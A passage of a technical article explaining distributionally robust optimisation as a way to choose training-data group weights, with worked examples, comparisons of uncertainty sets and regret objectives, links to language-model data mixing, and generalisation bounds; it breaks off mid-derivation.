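# Distributionally robust optimisation as a theory of data weighting: generalisation bounds, penalties on group weights, and language-model training data

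## What it means to weight training data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of training a statistical model so that its worst result, over a chosen range of test conditions, is as good as possible. It comes from statistics and operations research, and machine-learning researchers use it when the data a model will be used on may differ in make-up from its training data. In the simplest version, the training data falls into known groups, such as hospitals, languages or kinds of text, and DRO is a rule for deciding how much each group should count. Anyone who mixes data from several sources has to choose these weights, usually without knowing the mixture the finished model will be used on.

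### The average that training minimises

A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if that probability is 1, log 2 (about 0.69) if it is 1/2, and about 1.39 if it is 1/4.

Training searches for parameters θ that make the average loss over the training examples small, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). (Engineers also call these parameters "weights", an unrelated use of the word.) The goal is a low true average, meaning the expected loss on fresh examples. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the difference between the training average and the true average the generalisation gap. A model that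 merely memorises its examples can have a training loss of zero and be useless on anything new. The standard check, which *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes, is to keep some data out of training and compare the model's loss on it with the training loss.

Now suppose the data comes in K groups, with m_k examples in group k and m in total. Write L_k(θ) for the true average loss on group k and L̂_k(θ) for the average over its m_k training examples. The plain training average is then exactly

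Σ_k (m_k/m) · L̂_k(θ).

Minimising the average loss over 900 encyclopaedia articles and 100 court judgments gives encyclopaedia articles a weight of 0.9 and court judgments a weight of 0.1. Whoever assembled the data chose those weights, perhaps only because encyclopaedia articles were easier to get. Any group weights λ (non-negative numbers λ_1 to λ_K that sum to one) describe a possible test mixture, in which an example comes from group k with probability λ_k. The true loss on that mixture is Σ_k λ_k L_k(θ), where L_k(θ) is the true loss on group k.

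Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, question whether the sample proportions m_k/m are the right λ for federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train one shared model while the data stays on the devices. Whether a phone takes part may depend on whether it is charging and has a connection, so the proportions partly reflect charging habits. They imagine a training population dominated by expensive phones, where 70% of owners are technical users, and a model deployed to a wider public where only 5% are. More data from the same phones would shrink the generalisation gap but would not reduce this mismatch.

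### A certain source and a coin

Mohri and colleagues prove that the mismatch can do harm even with unlimited data, and their example can be worked by hand. It has one possible input and two classes, 0 and 1. Source A always gives class 1, and source B gives each class with probability 1/2. The model chooses only the probability p that it assigns to class 0.

If we pool the two sources equally, class 0 makes up a quarter of the data. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies, so ERM gives p = 1/4. Its loss on source A is log(4/3), about 0.29. On source B the loss is log 4 half the time and log(4/3) the other half, which averages to log(4/√3), about 0.84. Predicting p = 1/2 would do better on B, with a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on either source. No prediction has a lower worst-source loss, because the two classes are equally likely in B, where the expected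 loss cannot be below log 2. ERM's worst-source loss is therefore higher by log(2/√3), about 0.14, however many training examples there are.

The objective that picks p = 1/2 is the min-max objective of group DRO. In words: choose the model whose loss on its own worst permitted mixture is smallest. In symbols, with Λ for the uncertainty set, the set of group weights to guard against:

min_θ max_{λ ∈ Λ} Σ_k λ_k L_k(θ).

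If Λ contains every possible λ, the inner maximum is the largest group loss, since a weighted average never exceeds its largest member. In practice, we must use the training losses L̂_k in place of the true losses, so a generalisation bound must control the gap between the two maxima. A smaller Λ gives a less conservative objective.

One can read the formula as a game in which a learner picks θ to make the loss small and an opponent, who sees only losses, picks λ to make it large. In the two-source example, the learner starts with the pooled answer, p = 1/4. The loss is then 0.84 on B and 0.29 on A, so the opponent moves all the weight to B. The learner responds with p = 1/2, which makes the loss log 2 on both sources. All weights now give the same loss, but the learner stays at p = 1/2 only if all the weight is on B. With 80% of the weight on B, for instance, the learner would move to p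 = 0.4 and reduce the weighted loss to about 0.67. The game's equilibrium therefore puts all the weight on B, the coin.

That resting point is why DRO can serve as a theory of data weighting. The robust answer is the one that ordinary training would give on a particular mixture, here 100% B. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove that when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, so that any low point is the lowest), solving a DRO problem is equivalent to minimising the average loss over a suitable mixture. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, they prove only that a DRO solution is a point where the average loss over some mixture is flat, which could in principle be a peak. They think a peak is unlikely in large networks because the loss surfaces are nearly flat in most directions.

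### What the caution costs

In the example, training for the worst mixture lowers the loss on B from 0.84 to 0.69 but raises the loss on A from 0.29 to 0.69. The learner ends up predicting 50/50 odds for A, even though A never varies. B had the higher loss because it is noise, which no training can remove.

Słowik and Bottou raise the same worry about a group whose examples come from bad cameras, where plain DRO would make the model perform nearly as badly on every other group for small gains on that one. They propose subtracting a constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum, for example the lowest loss the model could reach on that group alone. For the two sources, those constants are 0 for A and log 2 for B, which moves the min-max answer to p = 1/5. This is more confident about class 1 than the pooled answer.

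| Objective | Probability of class 0 | Weight on B that gives this answer | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pooling | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Min-max | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Min-max after subtracting the best possible losses | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

So "protect the worst group" can push the weights in opposite directions, depending on how one measures worst.

DRO does better in another of Słowik and Bottou's examples, where a linear classifier is trained on a majority and a minority that need different decision boundaries. Minimising the average loss gets 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right, while DRO gets 83% and 82%. They report that average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, but that average counts the two groups equally. If each individual counts equally instead, DRO lowers overall accuracy once the majority exceeds about 63% of the population.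 Whether DRO is an improvement here depends on which average one cares about, and that choice cannot be settled mathematically.

### Where the rule comes from

Decision theorists call the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad Wald's maximin rule. Abraham Wald set out the full theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), where he treated a statistical decision as a game between an experimenter and Nature. Harold Freeman's entry *Abraham Wald* in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (2008) dates the principle to a 1939 paper and mentions a disagreement over how much it owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games.

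Wald thought the minimax rule reasonable when the experimenter has no probabilities for the possible states of the world, or does not know them. He conceded that Nature can hardly wish anyone harm, but thought it not unreasonable to act "as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk". He also proved that, under weak conditions, a minimax decision has the lowest average risk under the least favourable prior probabilities. When the states are groups, these probabilities are the opponent's λ, which in the example puts all the weight on the coin.

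*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces how the modern form took shape in operations research. Stochastic programming, which dates from 1955, minimised expected loss under a probability distribution that the planner had to know exactly. In 1973 Allen Soyster dropped the probabilities and guarded against the worst value in a set of possible values, an approach now called robust optimisation. Critics found it too conservative because it treats every value in the set alike, however implausible. DRO falls between the two approaches, keeping probabilities but guarding against the worst distribution in a set. Herbert Scarf had already done this in 1958 for a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

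Kuhn and colleagues also point to psychology for support. Offered a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on an urn with unknown proportions, many people prefer the known urn, even when the unknown one might be as good or better. This explains why worst-case reasoning appeals to people but doesn't show that a training run should follow it. The better argument for DRO is that if the test mixture is unknown, training should prepare for the worst *plausible* one, with care taken over which mixtures count as plausible.

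### Multiplying losses, changing sampling rates, collecting data

People say "weighting the data" for three different operations, and a result about one need not carry over to the others.

**Loss reweighting** keeps the original mix of examples and multiplies the loss of every example in group k by λ_k divided by m_k/m. **Resampling** instead draws from group k with probability λ_k, which in a fixed data set means repeating examples from scarce groups or dropping some from plentiful ones. In theory the two are interchangeable, since both have an average loss of Σ_k λ_k L̂_k(θ).

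Resampling and reweighting behave differently under stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the parameters in small steps, each based on a few random examples. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) consider two groups that make up 40% and 60% of a population but 90% and 10% of the sample. Reweighting multiplies the gradient of each example from the underrepresented group by six, but only one sampled example in ten comes from that group. The updates are therefore correct on average but vary widely from step to step.

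An and colleagues study a toy problem with one parameter and two minima, the lower of which belongs to the scarce group. With a step size of 0.5, a reweighted run that starts very close to the lower minimum soon leaves it and ends at the wrong one, while a resampled run that starts further away stays. This happens because, by their stability formula, each step near the right answer multiplies the expected squared distance from it by about 0.55 under resampling and about 1.3 under reweighting. Reweighting can also fail with smaller steps, as it does in a second toy problem with a step size of 0.12. Both problems are one-dimensional, but An and colleagues find the same advantage for resampling in classification, regression and reinforcement-learning experiments.

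**Collection** means deciding how many examples of each group to obtain in the first place, and it alone brings in new information. A hundred court judgments repeated ten times are still a hundred court judgments. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the true loss on group k as roughly

σ_k² · m_k^(−p) + τ_k² · m^(−q) + δ_k,

where p and q are positive constants. The first term shrinks with the group's own examples, the second with everybody's, and δ_k is a floor that no amount of data lowers (for the coin it would be log 2). If the constants are the same for every group, the best allocation even for *average* loss gives minorities more than their share of the population, because the first examples from a group are worth the most.

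Rolf and colleagues also prove that weights and allocations complement each other. For any target mixture, the lowest-variance estimate of the loss takes more examples from groups whose losses vary a lot and gives each of those examples a smaller weight. In their experiments, up-weighting scarce groups can help, but less than having the right data, and the benefit fades once every group is adequately represented.

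More data from a group does not reliably help that group either. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and trained them further on 11 data sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the extra training used only their images or none of them. On skin images, accuracy on one source of pictures was almost 10% lower if the extra training left that source out. Scarcity in the original data, poor starting performance and class imbalance all failed to predict which groups would respond. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters when the model already represents that group very differently from the rest, but their evidence is mostly correlational.

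This matters for group DRO because the opponent in the game moves weight towards whichever group has the highest loss. The move pays off only if that group's loss can come down. Someone who means to set group weights this way, or who has to judge a guarantee that somebody else claims for them, therefore needs answers to several questions:

- Which test mixtures belong in Λ, and which are too far-fetched to pay for?
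- With m_k examples from each group, how far above the training loss can the true loss on the worst mixture lie?
- How much should it cost the opponent to move λ away from the sample proportions?
- Which algorithm finds the min-max solution, and at what expense?
- Does a bound still tell us anything once a network is large enough to fit every training example?
- Do rules such as DoReMi, which uses group DRO to choose the mix of text for training a language model, keep any of these guarantees, and do they beat simply using equal weights or the sample proportions?

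## Choosing the test mixtures to guard against

A robust model is robust only to the test mixtures in its uncertainty set, and the choice of set also determines the data weights that the min-max game produces. The designer has to decide whether the opponent reweights single examples or whole groups, which weighting it starts from, how far it may move the weights, and what quantity it tries to maximise.

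### Examples or groups

The most general opponent reweights the m training examples individually. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study several sets of allowed weights. One set, which caps each example's weight at 1/(αm) for a chosen α between 0 and 1, gives an objective called conditional value at risk. With α = 0.1, an example can count for up to ten times its usual share. The opponent then spreads all the weight evenly over the tenth of the examples with the highest loss, so the objective is the average loss of that tenth. This requires no group labels, and the objective is at least as high as the average loss on any subpopulation that makes up a tenth of the data or more.

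But the worst tenth of a real data set contains a lot of mislabelled images and garbled text. In classification, guarding against the worst tenth may also leave the choice of classifier unchanged. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, again with α = 0.1. A classifier that is wrong on 4% of examples has a worst-case error of 40%, and one that is wrong on 5% has a worst-case error of 50%, so the ranking is the same as for average error. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) reaches this conclusion for f-divergence sets, which limit the average of a convex function of the ratio between new and old weights.

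In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) let only the shares of known groups change. One of their tasks is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. Their groups are the four combinations of bird and background, and the smallest has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The opponent can give waterbirds on land any share of the test mixture, but it cannot make blurry photographs more common within a group.

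The drawback is that someone has to define the groups. If a group combines an easy part and a hard part, its average hides the hard part. Sagawa and colleagues tested how exact the groups need to be using celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading clue is gender. They replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. These approximate groups still worked well in that test, with 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, against 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

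Mohri and colleagues also warn against using too many groups. If every phone is its own group, each group has few examples and the guarantee becomes weak, so they suggest clustering the phones. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) allows both kinds of shift, in the group weights and in the data inside each group. Finding the worst case within a group then means searching an infinite set of distributions, and for neural networks the method uses a penalised approximation instead.

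### The weights to start from

Reference weights matter as soon as there is a limit on how far λ may move. If group k has reference weight r_k, the group version of the cap above is λ_k ≤ r_k/α. In the earlier example of 900 encyclopaedia articles and 100 court judgments, with α = 1/2, the judgments can get at most 0.2 of the weight if the reference weights are the sample proportions. If the reference weights are equal, the opponent may put all the weight on the judgments. *Federated Learning with Relative Fairness* (Nakakita, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) uses equal reference weights, with a cap of 1/(αn) on each of n clients. The meaning of "conditional value at risk at level α" therefore depends on which reference weights a paper uses.

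Sample proportions are a reasonable starting point because the data exists to support them. *LinMix* (2026), a method for choosing the mix of text that trains a language model, starts from these proportions. It points out that raising a group far above its share means repeating its text, which brings diminishing returns after a few passes. Capping each group at κ times its natural share limits the repetition. If a training run reads only a fifth of the available text, κ = 5 is the largest cap that rules out repetition. This cap corresponds to α = 1/5, so α here is the fraction of the available text that the run reads.

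Sample proportions are also an accident of collection, as the phone example showed. One sign of a bad choice is a rare group that has the highest loss and whose weight stays at its cap for the whole run. Equal weights avoid this, but they depend on how the groups are drawn, so splitting one group in two doubles the weight of its material relative to the other groups. An estimate of the mixture at deployment, where there is one, seems a better reference than either.

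### How far the weights may move

Suppose four groups have losses of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and the reference weights are equal. The opponent's best move depends on the set:

| Uncertainty set | Worst-case weights | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference weights only | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 0.2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Cap with α = 1/2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
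| Every mixture | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

Allowing every mixture of the groups leaves no settings to choose, but the objective then equals the highest group loss. The other three losses could all rise to 2.0 without changing it.

The cap averages over the worst groups instead of taking only the worst one. With K groups and equal reference weights, α = 1/K brings back the single worst group and α = 1 gives the plain average. The worst case also has a convenient second form,

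min_η { η + (1/α) · Σ_k r_k · max(L_k − η, 0) },

where η is a threshold and only groups with losses above it add to the sum. (For the four groups, η = 1.5 gives 1.5 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.75.) Training can therefore minimise over θ and one extra number, with no opponent at all. The drawback is the sharp cut-off. A group just below the threshold has no weight, and a small change in its loss can bring it in.

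A divergence ball contains all λ within a chosen distance, the radius, of the reference weights. For the chi-squared divergence, the distance is Σ_k (λ_k − r_k)²/r_k, although Levy and colleagues use half of this. The opponent multiplies each r_k by 1 + c(L_k − L̄), where L̄ is the average loss under the reference weights and c is as large as the radius allows. This formula holds as long as it makes no weight negative. In the table, c is 0.8. Weight changes gradually with loss, and every group keeps some weight when the ball is small. Unlike α, the radius has no simple interpretation, so one has to tune it or replace it with a penalty on moving the weights.

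If Λ is too small, the trained model is almost the same as one trained with the reference weights, and the worst group's loss on held-out data barely changes. If Λ is too large, the weight concentrates on one group and the average loss rises for little gain. The guarantee of Mohri and colleagues still holds for a test distribution outside Λ, but it loosens by the largest possible loss times the distance from that distribution to the nearest mixture in Λ.

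### Which quantity to compare

Everything so far minimises the loss itself, which can go wrong, as in the earlier coin example. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a similar example. One source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must guess either 0.3 or 0.6 for both sources, and its loss is the squared error. Guessing 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.04 on the steady source and 0.29 on the random one, while guessing 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Plain DRO therefore picks 0.6, which has the smaller worst-case loss. This lowers the loss on the random source by 0.03 but raises it on the steady source by 0.21. Of the loss on the random source, 0.25 is noise that no guess can remove.

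Agarwal and Zhang propose comparing regret, which is a model's loss on a mixture minus the lowest loss that any allowed model reaches on that mixture. This gives 0.3. If Λ contains every mixture, comparing regret is equivalent to subtracting a constant from each group's loss, as Słowik and Bottou propose, with the constant set to the group's lowest achievable loss, r*_k. This is because regret is a convex function of λ, so it is largest when all the weight is on a single group. For a smaller Λ the two methods can differ, because one model has to serve all the groups. The lowest achievable loss on a mixture is therefore usually higher than the weighted average of the r*_k, and regret subtracts that higher loss.

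In practice, the r*_k are usually unknown, as *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) notes. Słowik and Bottou suggest estimating them by training a separate model for each group, adding data from other groups at a tuned weight if the group is small, and measuring the model's loss on held-out data. If an estimate is too low, for instance because it is the training loss of a model that memorised its examples, the group appears to have more room for improvement than it does and receives too much weight. If the estimate is too high, a group that could still improve may appear unable to.

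Regret can also choose badly when its benchmarks are right. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two groups:

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | just over 0.5 | 0.4 | just over 0.5 | just over 0.5 |

Minimising the worst regret selects B, although C is almost as good on group 1 and far better on group 2. The benchmark of zero on group 1 comes from model A, which is useless on group 2. Agarwal and Zhang think minimising the worst raw loss gives the better choice here. They also think such cases can arise in practice when the best models for different groups vary greatly, perhaps because of overfitting.

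Słowik and Bottou call any constants subtracted from the group losses calibration constants, whether or not they represent noise. Sagawa and colleagues *add* C/√m_k to the loss of group k, where C is a tuned number, because a small group's training loss understates its true loss by more than a large group's does. On the bird photographs this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The gain on the celebrity photographs was only about one point. The constants can therefore give more weight to small groups or less weight to noisy ones, and if a group is both small and noisy, the user has to judge which matters more. DoReMi, a rule for mixing language-model training text, gets its constants from a reference model. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes it as minimising the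 worst-case excess loss.

Nakakita and colleagues object that none of this controls inequality between groups, and propose using the ratio of the largest losses to the smallest. In practice they minimise the large losses minus a fraction of the small ones. The combined weights can then be negative for groups that are doing well. When they are, a higher loss on those groups improves the objective, which is therefore no longer a way of weighting data.

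When the losses are convex, choosing constants is equivalent to choosing weights, because raising a group's weight has the same effect as lowering its constant. Słowik and Bottou prefer to set the constants because r*_k is a natural reference point and because no DRO solution can do better than r*_k on group k. If r*_k is itself unacceptable, DRO will not help, and the remedy is better data or a better model.

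### When fixed weights would do the same job

For convex losses, the robust model also minimises the weighted loss for some fixed weights λ*. To prove this, let h(θ, λ) = Σ_k λ_k L_k(θ). Let θ* be the robust model, which minimises max_λ h(θ, λ). Let λ* be the hardest mixture in Λ, the one whose lowest achievable loss is highest, so that it maximises min_θ h(θ, λ).

In any such game, max_λ min_θ h is at most min_θ max_λ h, because it helps to move second. The minimax theorem makes the two equal if each L_k is continuous and convex and if the sets of allowed θ and λ are convex, closed and bounded. We then have

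min_θ h(θ, λ*) = max_λ h(θ*, λ) ≥ h(θ*, λ*) ≥ min_θ h(θ, λ*).

The two ends are equal, so everything in between equals them too. In particular, h(θ*, λ*) = min_θ h(θ, λ*), so θ* is among the models that minimise the loss weighted by λ*. Sagawa and colleagues prove this for general convex sets of distributions, not only for mixtures of groups.

In the two-source example, a mixture with weight λ_B on the coin produces class 0 with probability λ_B/2. The lowest achievable cross-entropy loss on this mixture is the entropy of its class probabilities, which increases with λ_B. The hardest mixture is therefore all coin (λ_B = 1), and its lowest achievable loss is log 2, which equals the min-max value.

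The robust solution is among the minimisers of the λ*-weighted loss, but other minimisers may have a higher worst-group loss. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 and the two group losses are θ and 1 − θ. The robust solution is θ = 1/2 and the weights λ* are equal, so the weighted loss is 1/2 for every θ. Ordinary training on λ* could therefore return θ = 0, whose worst-group loss is 1. This cannot happen if the weighted loss has only one minimiser.

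The theorem also gives no way to guess λ* in advance. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with the common recipe of drawing equally from every group:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Celebrities | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling gets most of the benefit. In the sentence-pair task, the model must judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and negation words are the misleading clue. Equal sampling does worse than no weighting there, and it seems to have given too much weight to the rare group and too little to the others. Because these networks do not have convex losses, we cannot tell from the experiment whether better fixed weights would have matched DRO.

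### When no weights recover the robust model

Without convexity, λ* may not exist. Suppose there are only three models, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. The third is the robust choice. But for any group weights, one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so weighted training never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample with a continuous parameter and two data points. In theirs, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

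What survives is Słowik and Bottou's weaker result that some weighted loss is flat at any DRO minimum. (If no mixture of the group gradients were zero, some small step would lower every group's loss at once.) Their example of a flat point that is useless has losses

L_1(w) = tanh(1 + w) + εw² and L_2(w) = tanh(1 − w) + εw²,

with ε small. The larger of the two is lowest at w = 0, where both are about 0.76. The weighted loss has a slope at 0 of about 0.42(λ_1 − λ_2), so only equal weights make it flat, and with equal weights the curve bends downwards on both sides. With ε = 0.01, minimising the equally weighted loss takes w to about 2.75 or −2.75. The average loss there is only 0.10, but the larger loss has risen to 1.07.

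They also prove a converse. For any weights, a local minimum w* of the weighted loss is also a local minimum of a DRO problem whose calibration constants are the group losses at w*. If it were not, a small step would lower every group's loss and therefore the weighted loss, contradicting the choice of w*. Every data mixture therefore leads to a solution of some robust problem, so the fact that a mixture comes from DRO is no reason to prefer it until we know the constants.

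The failure probably matters less in practice than the counterexamples suggest. The usual algorithms raise the weight of the worst group while they reduce the weighted loss, so they cannot settle at a peak of that loss. In the tanh example, such an algorithm raises the weight on the group with the higher loss until one valley disappears, and then jumps to the other. Słowik and Bottou conclude that there is no substantial difference between running an efficient DRO algorithm and minimising a well-chosen mixture. In the abstract of a later version, *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (2022), they go further and state that every DRO problem has an equivalent data distribution. For non-convex losses, that claim is stronger than their theorem about flat points. They add that fighting bias still does not reduce to finding one unbiased data set.

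### Optimising over functions

There are two ways to restore the equivalence, both of which enlarge the set of models. One is to let the learner pick a model at random each time. Choosing between the two specialists above by a coin flip gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each group, which is lower than the compromise gives. But people generally want to deploy one fixed model, and *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows that turning a randomised predictor into a deterministic one is computationally hard in general, even when ordinary training is easy.

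The other way is to average predictions. Cross-entropy is not convex in a network's parameters, but it is convex in the predicted probabilities. *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) therefore lets the learner choose any bounded function from inputs to predictions, and proves that the minimax theorem then holds, so that fitting the hardest mixture solves group DRO. For cross-entropy, the difficulty of a mixture is the average entropy of the label once the input is known, and for squared error it is the average variance. Both are concave in λ, so a simple uphill search finds the hardest mixture, λ*. The best predictor for a mixture is also unique under both losses, so the predictor fitted to λ* must be the group DRO solution.

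Their method trains one model per group, uses the combined predictions to search for λ*, and then either trains a new model on that mixture or averages the group models. On short sequences from artificial random processes, it found better mixtures than DoReMi, group DRO or equal weights. However, they chose each method's settings by its loss on the test set, which makes all the methods look better than they are. With XGBoost, a decision-tree method, it matched or beat balanced data on every variation of two tabular data sets, and improved worst-group accuracy by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points in the three clearest cases. If the groups have different inputs, the search also needs to know how likely each input is in each group, which is hard to estimate for images or long text. Since the hardest mixture is the least predictable one, the method favours noisy data as much as any other method that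 uses raw loss.

Working over functions also shows when DRO gives no reason to prefer one data weighting over another. The best predictor for a mixture averages the groups' own best predictions at each input, in proportion to λ_k times the probability of that input in group k. If the groups agree on the right prediction wherever their inputs overlap, this average is the same for all weights that leave no group out, so the choice among those weights makes no difference given enough capacity and unlimited data. Text is probably close to this case, because it is usually clear whether a long enough passage comes from an encyclopaedia or a court judgment, and a large enough model can treat the two separately.

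Weights matter for such groups because models and data sets are finite. The hardest mixture therefore depends on the model as well as the data, so weights that are right for a small model may be wrong for a large one. With little data, the group with the highest training loss may not be the group with the highest expected loss.

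## Deriving a bound when each example can be reweighted

The min-max objective is defined by true losses, but in training we have only the losses on a finite sample. Choosing a model by those losses favours models that fit the sample by chance. Suppose a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin flips in advance. With probability about 62%, at least one of them gets all ten right. ERM would then pick such a person, who has zero training error but a true error of one half.

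The usual approach is to bound the gap between training loss and true loss for all candidate models at once. The bound then grows with the complexity of the model class, which is roughly the number of different loss patterns its models can produce. DRO offers two alternatives. One uses an uncertainty set large enough to contain the true distribution, and the other uses a much smaller set whose worst case acts as a penalty on variance. Both start by assuming that test data has the same distribution as the training data, so the reweighting accounts for an unlucky training sample, and a change of mixture between training and test is an extra complication.

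### If the uncertainty set contains the truth

Let P be the true distribution and L(θ) the true average loss of model θ. Let W(θ) be the highest average loss that any distribution in the uncertainty set gives that model. The DRO solution θ_rob minimises W, and the best model θ_best minimises L. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the two models in three steps:

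1. If the set contains P, then L(θ_rob) ≤ W(θ_rob), because P is one of the distributions in the maximum.
2. W(θ_rob) ≤ W(θ_best), because no model has a lower W than θ_rob.
3. W(θ_best) is L(θ_best) plus the amount by which the opponent can raise the loss of θ_best.

The robust model's true loss therefore exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most W(θ_best) − L(θ_best). This bound can fail only if the set misses P, so its probability of failure is at most the probability of a miss. Step 1 gives a usable certificate because we can compute W(θ_rob) from the data, but we can't compute the excess in step 3 because we don't know θ_best.

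No other model appears in the result. The same argument fails at step 1 for ERM, because ERM chooses its model for its low training loss, which may be far below its true loss. Repairing the step requires controlling the gap between the two losses for every model that ERM might have chosen. With DRO, step 1 holds for all models if the set contains P, and whether it contains P does not depend on the models. If the set contains the fair coin, every guesser, including the lucky one, has a worst-case error of at least one half.

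The difficulty has moved to the size of the set. Zeng and Lam work out the case of a ball in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions. It is the largest difference in average value that any function of size at most 1, from a chosen family, has under the two distributions. A function called a kernel defines both the family and the size of its members. Suppose that B bounds the kernel and that the loss of θ_best, as a function of the example, belongs to the family and has size H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample lies within

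η = (B/√m) · (1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))

of the truth. If we use η as the radius, every distribution in the ball is within 2η of P, by the triangle inequality. The average loss of θ_best can therefore rise by at most 2ηH. With B = 1 and 95% confidence, this is about 6.9·H/√m, however many models there are.

Zeng and Lam point out that the bound still relies on a uniform argument, because a sample is close to P in MMD only if it gets the averages of all the functions in the family nearly right. The ordinary ERM bound is better if the model class is small compared with the set of functions of size up to H. A richer class can also change θ_best, and therefore H. Many losses are outside the family. For example, with the popular Gaussian kernel the family contains no polynomial except zero, so it excludes the squared error of a linear model. Zeng and Lam extend the bound to some of these losses, but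 the error then shrinks only like a power of 1/log m.

The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another, avoids that restriction. It requires only that the loss change at a limited rate as the example changes. But in d > 2 dimensions the radius shrinks like m^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data, which is about a million times as much when d = 20.

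The same three steps work when the test distribution differs from the training distribution, provided the ball is large enough to contain the test distribution. With an MMD ball, the radius is the distance between the two distributions plus η, and the excess loss is at most 2H times that radius. More data shrinks only η. Zeng and Lam argue that DRO has an advantage because the corresponding ERM bound multiplies the distance between the distributions by the size of the *largest* loss function in the class. This argument compares two upper bounds, and the DRO bound requires knowing that distance.

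### Why a reweighted sample misses the truth

The covering argument has a problem in the special case of reweighting. A chi-squared or KL ball around the sample contains only distributions on the sampled points, since the divergence is infinite or undefined for any other distribution. A continuous distribution gives every finite set of points probability zero, so no such ball contains it, whatever the radius. In the coin example, the opponent can make some of the ten flips count more than others but cannot change how they landed, so the lucky guesser's worst-case error stays at zero. Text is discrete, but the same problem arises because the next document a model is given is almost never one of its training documents.

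One way round it is to assume that the data can take only s different values. For this case Zeng and Lam prove a chi-squared bound with a radius of

(s + 2 log(4/δ) + 2√(s log(4/δ)))/m.

The divergence here divides each squared difference by the candidate's probability, whereas the chi-squared divergence used so far divides by the reference probability, so the two radii are not interchangeable. The excess loss shrinks like √(s/m), but the theorem requires m to be at least 10⁶·s²/(p³δ²), where p is the probability of the rarest value. With ten equally likely values and 95% confidence, this means at least 40 trillion examples. The requirement comes from a general theorem about the accuracy of the chi-squared approximation, so a sharper proof could probably reduce it.

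Another way is to move the centre of the ball, either by spreading each sampled point's probability over its neighbourhood or by fitting a parametric distribution. The opponent then reweights the result. The bound gains a term for the error this smoothing introduces in the average loss of θ_best. Zeng and Lam give the general form and leave explicit rates to future work, though they expect the rate to get worse, much as it does for the Wasserstein distance. The finite case is the relevant one for group weights because a mixture of K known groups is a distribution over K labels.

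### A small ball as a penalty on variance

A ball that misses the truth can still give a valid bound on the loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show this for a chi-squared ball that shrinks as the sample grows. Let ℓ_i be the loss on example i, L̂ the average of these losses and s² their variance. The opponent chooses weights q_i that are non-negative, sum to one and satisfy

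Σ_i (q_i − 1/m)² ≤ 2ρ/m²,

where ρ sets the size of the ball. This limits the chi-squared divergence from equal weights to 2ρ/m.

Write u_i = q_i − 1/m for the change in weight. The changes sum to zero, so subtracting L̂ from every loss makes no difference, and the reweighted loss is

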